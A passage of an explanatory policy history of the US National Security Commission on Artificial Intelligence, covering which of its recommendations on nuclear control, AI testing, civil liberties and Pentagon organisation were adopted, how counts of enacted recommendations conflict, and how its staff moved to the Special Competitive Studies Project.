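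The Commission wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It reasoned that each country would be less tempted to automate its launch decisions if it trusted the others not to. The Biden administration adopted the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

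This recommendation had the clearest result, although Russia was not part of the 2024 statement and nobody can verify it. The pledge also does not cover the use of AI for early warning of attacks, which the Commission wanted, and a human acting on a false warning could still make a catastrophic mistake.

The Commission wanted the United States to discuss AI in its existing strategic talks with Russia and to set up similar talks with China. It hoped these would lead to an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent incidents at sea. The United States suspended its strategic talks with Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these covered AI risks in general and produced no agreement on military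 incidents.

In February 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries later endorsed. It covers much of what the Commission had asked for, including testing, training and legal review, but it is not binding. American support for such statements has since weakened. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign the joint declaration.

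The Commission asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to research ways for a country to show that a weapon works as intended without revealing secrets. For example, a weapon could keep tamper-proof records of its operation, and inspectors could check a sample if they suspected a violation. There is little public evidence that any such method is ready for use in a treaty.

To limit proliferation, the same departments were to research and develop features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming advanced weapons. The United States had shared a comparable technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The Commission was unsure whether an equivalent existed for AI that would not also make the weapon much more effective. Such locks would do little about makeshift weapons built from commercial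 parts. At a CNAS (2021) event in the week of the report's release, the researcher Helen Toner named the spread of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, such as autonomous drones, as one of two main types of risk from military competition in AI.

### Testing, and more general AI

Confidence in autonomous weapons depends on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that show whether a system works as intended. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, Chapter 7 of the report, explains why older testing methods are not enough. AI systems often fail near the limits of their abilities, which are hard to know in advance. Enemies can attack the systems, and operators may trust them too much or too little. A system that has passed its tests may need retesting when its data or task changes.

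The Commission concluded that the government needed "an entirely new type of TEVV" (test, evaluation, verification and validation). It asked the Pentagon to test AI continuously, build better physical and virtual test ranges, and make testing tools available across the department. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to provide and update measures of performance. The Commission also wanted systems that monitor their own components and limit the damage when one fails. It recommended that every department or agency critical to national security, and each branch of the armed forces, have a full-time senior official for responsible AI.

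The Commission's judgment that existing Pentagon procedures were good enough is hard to reconcile with its admission in Chapter 7 that agencies had no common measures of whether an AI system would perform as intended. An official could follow every step of the approval process for an AI weapon and still lack the evidence needed for a sound decision. Chapter 4 refers readers to Chapter 7 for changes to testing, so the Commission knew that the procedures needed work. Its judgment is best read as confidence that the Pentagon could fix them.

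Progress has been slow. A later National Academies study on how the Air Force should test AI repeated the Commission's demand for justified confidence and found that the service had so far adopted little AI. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft* outlines an international standard for AI testing, but it provides only a general framework to help organisations design their own tests. NIST left out detailed methods because the field is changing quickly.

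The report devotes much less space to AI that could match humans across a wide range of tasks. *AI in Context*, a background chapter, describes the abilities of existing systems as deep but narrow. The Commission's January 2021 draft described breakthroughs towards more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The final report recognises that such advances could bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks. It recommends that the government monitor them and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with the country's goals and values.

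Safety researchers had asked for more. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and its two partners wanted government forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence, which they thought might arrive in "coming years or decades". They also asked for:

- more federal money for research on AI safety and ethics
- rewards inside the Pentagon for people who find flaws before a system enters service
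- safety standards in Pentagon purchasing
- a clearly defined purpose for each AI system before development begins
- a presidential order on autonomous weapons, covering proliferation, nuclear stability and escalation

The Commission adopted much of the advice on research and testing, but none of its Chapter 4 recommendations calls for the presidential order. Congress later told the Pentagon, in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, to set up a steering committee on the most advanced forms of AI, including artificial general intelligence.

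### Civil liberties

The Commission also considered how the government might use AI on Americans. Chapter 8 of its report, *Upholding Democratic Values*, warns that AI can combine scattered records into a revealing picture of someone's movements and behaviour. Companies hold much of this information, and the law on when officials may obtain it is unsettled. Facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour.

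The Commission wanted tests for privacy and fairness, ways for people to challenge decisions that affected them, and more public information about the government's use of AI. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed several of the proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a stronger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

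EPIC objected that the Commission had not proposed any substantive limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact. The Commission had written that it would "not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what was permissible, and it proposed a task force to recommend legal restrictions instead. Some commissioners and members of the oversight board defended this idea together in The Hill's *Caution ahead*. EPIC thought a task force would merely postpone the problem, because the technology would develop faster than the rules. The Commission could fairly reply that national security agencies use AI for very different purposes and that one set of limits might not suit them all. But it had given Congress draft laws on many other subjects.

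The executive branch later set some limits. In October 2024 the White House (2024) issued a memorandum that urged faster use of AI for national security, and an accompanying framework banned certain uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. A president can replace such a policy without asking Congress. Oversight has also weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without the quorum it needed for much of its work.

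### Pentagon procedures since 2021

The Commission had confidence in the Pentagon largely because of DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version required that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

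The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The revision kept both requirements, added the department's ethical principles for AI and created a working group to advise on reviews. This supports the Commission's view that the procedures could adapt. However, the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to notify it of such waivers.

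The procedures also depend on the people who carry them out. The Commission cited military lawyers and rigorous testing as reasons for confidence. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, and in May he ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half. Both decisions weakened the checks the Commission had relied on, though neither changed the directive.

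In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the AI company Anthropic's refusal to allow its products to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), took this as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November, but that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional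 retaliation.

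## How many recommendations were enacted, and how the work continued after 2021

Nobody has published a reliable total of the Commission's recommendations that became law or policy. The Commission counted at least 19 in the defence law for fiscal 2021, and Congress took up more the following year. Larger figures circulate, but checking shows they are unreliable. Many of the Commission's staff followed Schmidt to his think tank, SCSP, which his family funds.

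### From memo to statute

The Commission gave Congress text it could use almost unchanged. NSCAI's March 2020 memo, *First Quarter Recommendations*, included an appendix of legislative language and a table of costs. The Commission asked lawmakers to fund defence programmes by moving money within the existing budget, so they could agree without raising total defence spending.

The Commission's drafts still needed sponsors in Congress, and it had two reliable ones on the House Armed Services Committee, Democrat Jim Langevin and Republican Elise Stefanik, who had worked together to create the Commission in 2018. On 17 September 2020, the subcommittee Langevin chaired held a hearing on the early recommendations. The hearing was published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021).

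The Commission kept working to get its recommendations adopted after delivering the final report. Bajraktari said it would spend six months on implementation with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. Commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA. Later in 2021, Langevin and Stefanik offered 11 amendments to the fiscal 2022 bill, all based on the Commission's recommendations, and the committee adopted them by voice vote. Langevin's announcement, which Vote Smart republished, describes several of them. One created a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon, and another required a strategy for competing in the information environment, including the use of AI in information operations.

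Approval in committee is only an early step, because the House and Senate must later agree on a single text. But Bartels (2022), in *How the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for Fiscal Year 2023*, calls the NDAA one of the few authorization bills that Congress reliably passes every year. When President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act in December 2020 over matters unrelated to AI, Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Minor changes to Pentagon AI policy would have struggled to get a vote of their own, so it helped that they were in the same bill as military pay.

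### One recommendation, followed through

The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which promoted and coordinated AI across the Pentagon, reported to the department's chief information officer. In March 2020 the Commission argued that AI projects were running into structural barriers that only senior leaders could remove. It recommended that the director report directly to the secretary of defense, and that a three-star officer with significant operational experience continue to run the centre.

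Section 232 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA had the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the chief information officer, according to *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The Commission had wanted the director to report to the secretary.

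In 2022 the Pentagon folded the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary but had a civilian head. In August 2025 it placed that office under the under secretary for research and engineering. A reviewer could reasonably have called this recommendation mostly adopted in 2021, but that was much harder to argue by late 2025.

Other proposals in the same memo also came out of Congress in a weaker form.

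| Commission's proposal, March 2020 | What the fiscal 2021 NDAA did |
|---|---|
| A steering committee on emerging technology with three joint heads: the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, the second-ranking military officer and the second-ranking national intelligence official | Section 236 allowed the Pentagon to set up such a committee but did not require it. The intelligence official was not among the named members, and the committee was to expire in October 2024. |
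| A task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, giving researchers computing power and government data, plus $25 million for the first year of a pilot | Section 5106 created the task force, whose job was to study feasibility and write a plan. |
| A new balance between personnel staff, hiring managers and senior leaders in technical hiring | Section 1751 told the secretary of defense to review the guidance on direct hiring and issue a new version within 180 days. |

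Even successful proposals can take years to carry out. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the research resource in January 2024, almost four years after the memo.

### The competing counts

The figure of 19 recommendations enacted in the fiscal 2021 law comes from the Commission itself. In September 2021 it put the number at "over 19", as Leishman reported in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told the AI newsletter The Batch that the number was 19. The count covers recommendations made in 2020, since Congress passed the law before the Commission finished its final report. It includes measures only loosely related to AI, such as testing recruits' aptitude for computational thinking.

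Neither account specifies whether the 19 include partly adopted recommendations. The Commission probably counted generously, since several of its main proposals for that year passed only in weakened form. Stanford HAI's summary lists 20 AI provisions in the same law, but it does not resolve the question because some of them did not come from the Commission. The National AI Initiative, for example, began as a bill in the House science committee.

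The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) gives a much larger figure, citing Wired for the claim that over 190 laws had included the Commission's recommendations in 2021 alone. This is impossible, because the National Archives' *117th Congress* lists only 81 public laws for the entire session that began on 3 January 2021, including one about a monument to Medal of Honor recipients and another about treatments for the disease ALS. About 60 laws left over from the previous Congress also took effect in the first weeks of January, but adding them still leaves the total well short of 190. The number may have started as a count of bills or of separate provisions rather than laws.

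The third figure, which circulates online, is that Congress or the executive branch had carried out about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024. Here it is at least clear that executive action counts, but the figure is poorly sourced. Two documents are cited for it. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* contains no such percentage, and it covers a law President Biden signed in December 2021, so it could hardly measure progress up to 2024. The other document is the report of a House task force on AI with 12 members from each party. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) goes through that report section by section and mentions no score for the Commission.

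Calculating any percentage also requires an agreed total number of recommendations. The Commission issued five reports, revising and repeating proposals from one to the next. Some were for Congress and others for the executive branch, as with the 35 covered in Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress*. Outsiders also cannot count the recommendations on foreign threats in the March 2020 memo's classified annex.

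### The official record that stayed out of sight

Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA, which ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* reproduces, required the secretary of defense to report to Congress every year for two years on the Commission's recommendations to the Pentagon. The secretary had to decide whether to implement each one, then either explain why not or give a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal powers needed. The secretary also had to identify recommendations that the department was "already implementing through a separate line of effort". Yearly briefings were to cover progress and the funding for each project.

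With these reports, readers could answer most questions about the Pentagon's share of the recommendations. But the law required the department to send them only to the congressional defence committees, and no public copy appears to exist. Even a complete set would not cover immigration, civilian research or anything else beyond the Pentagon's control.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 law to advise on cyber security, has kept a better record of what happened to its recommendations. It began publishing yearly assessments while it was still a government body, and its private successor, CSC 2.0, has continued them. Each recommendation gets a grade, from fully implemented to facing significant barriers. In the 2024 edition, about 80% of the 82 original recommendations were graded as implemented or close to it. In the 2025 edition, the fully implemented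 share fell from just under half to about a third because staff and budget cuts had undone earlier progress. The people who assign the grades have an interest in the result, but readers can check each one.

Unlike the AI Commission, the Solarium Commission also had four sitting legislators among its members. They included Langevin, and they could promote its proposals in Congress themselves.

The AI Commission's success rate probably varies widely depending on whether partial progress counts, as it does for a similar body. The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a group of House Armed Services members, found that 14 of its own 55 recommendations were fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 were partly done or under way, and 7 had stalled. Its success rate is 25% if only the first group counts and 87% if the second does too.

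### Adoption and credit

The adoption of a recommendation does not necessarily mean that the Commission caused it. The research resource, for example, had other powerful supporters. In its March 2020 memo, NSCAI cited a similar call from 22 universities, led by Stanford, and Stanford HAI says it had a leading role in shaping the legislation. The Commission helped by adding a national security argument for a resource that universities already wanted.

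The Commission's claim to credit is weaker for the State Department's cyberspace bureau. Rigler told The Batch that the department formed the bureau in January 2021 in response to the Commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress of its plan in June 2019, before the Commission had published any recommendations, and the Solarium Commission had also called for a cyber bureau. At most, the AI Commission helped speed up an existing plan.

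The 11 amendments of 2021 are stronger evidence of the Commission's influence, because their sponsors said openly that they were implementing its recommendations. But Langevin and Stefanik had created the Commission because they already thought the armed forces needed to move faster on AI. It did not have to change their minds, but it gave them detailed proposals, legal text and the backing of well-known technologists. Its influence was probably greatest on small organisational questions, where few other groups were lobbying and a finished draft could decide whether anything happened.

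### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt announced SCSP on 5 October 2021, four days after the Commission closed. He modelled it on the Rockefeller family's Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which Henry Kissinger directed. SCSP is a subsidiary of the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the Schmidts' private foundation. It aims to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness, and its work covers AI, other technologies, the economy and society.

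Much of the Commission's staff moved to SCSP. Bajraktari became president and chief executive, and Michael Gable, the Commission's chief of staff, became executive vice president. Angela Ponmakha, who had been the federal official responsible for the Commission's compliance with open-meetings law, became vice president and chief of staff. Robert Work joined the board of advisers. SCSP had about 30 full-time staff in late 2023, slightly more than the Commission's 26, and has since grown to about 50. Schmidt was its founding chair. His present role is unclear, because one 2026 report called him a former chair while other listings that year still named him as chair.

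The board also includes Mac Thornberry, who picked Schmidt for the Commission when he was the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee. The fiscal 2021 NDAA, the law that contained the 19 recommendations, is named after Thornberry. The other advisers are Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

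SCSP's first big report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), argued that the contest with China would largely be decided by 2030. SCSP published a paper on defence that October. In 2023 it published a memo on which government bodies might oversee AI, a report on generative AI, and a framework, written with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for identifying the uses of AI with the most serious consequences. It also ran war games with the RAND Corporation to see how commercial technology might help Taiwan resist a Chinese invasion. In March 2025 it urged the new Trump administration to adopt a national robotics strategy.

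SCSP also pays for research by others. It gave the Australian Strategic Policy Institute a grant for a tracker that compares countries' research in critical technologies. The tracker, published in March 2023, showed China ahead in 37 of 44 fields. SCSP had therefore funded research that supported its own warnings, though this does not make the tracker wrong.

SCSP's events attract senior officials. Speakers at its September 2022 summit included the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. Sullivan announced a change in technology policy. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but in some technologies it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". This went beyond the two-generation lead that the Commission had recommended for chips. Three weeks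 later, the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China.

SCSP's proposals are hard to trace into policy. One possible example is the Pentagon's Replicator programme of August 2023, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. SCSP's defence paper had called for dispersed, networked forces in which people and machines work together, and Hicks, who announced Replicator, had spoken at two SCSP events. But the war in Ukraine was also showing the value of cheap drones every day, and Pentagon researchers had worked on the idea for years.

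SCSP may also have influenced federal policy on fusion energy. In October 2025, a commission it convened, whose leaders included senators from both parties, called for a one-time federal investment of $10 billion. The Department of Energy set up an Office of Fusion the following month and published a final fusion roadmap in June 2026. The timing is consistent with SCSP's influence, but the fusion industry was also lobbying for more support, and more than 800 experts contributed to the roadmap. In both examples SCSP was one of many possible influences, and there is no equivalent of the draft statutes that show the Commission's influence.

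### A public commission's work in private hands

The Wire China reported that many people praise Schmidt's efforts to help the United States compete with China, while others think he has too much influence. EPIC, which had sued the Commission for its records, described his work on federal AI policy alongside a list of his investments, including a 20% stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw.

Moving the work to SCSP makes one of these worries worse, because SCSP is a private body and neither the Federal Advisory Committee Act nor the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The courts had forced the Commission to open its meetings and publish its papers, but SCSP can meet officials in private, and outsiders have no right to see its drafts or correspondence. Its advisers also do not have to file the ethics forms that commissioners did.

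SCSP describes itself as a bipartisan non-profit working for national competitiveness, and its advisers come from both parties. The critics' complaint is about money and access rather than party bias, and a board drawn from both parties can still depend on a single donor. SCSP has less formal standing than the Commission had. Congress never asked for its advice, and tax law penalises private foundations that lobby for particular bills, although they may publish non-partisan analysis and answer written requests from committees.

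Public and private work have continued to overlap. In the fiscal 2022 NDAA, Congress created a similar commission on biotechnology, and Schmidt became a member. In April 2025, that commission and SCSP jointly hosted a summit on AI and biotechnology.
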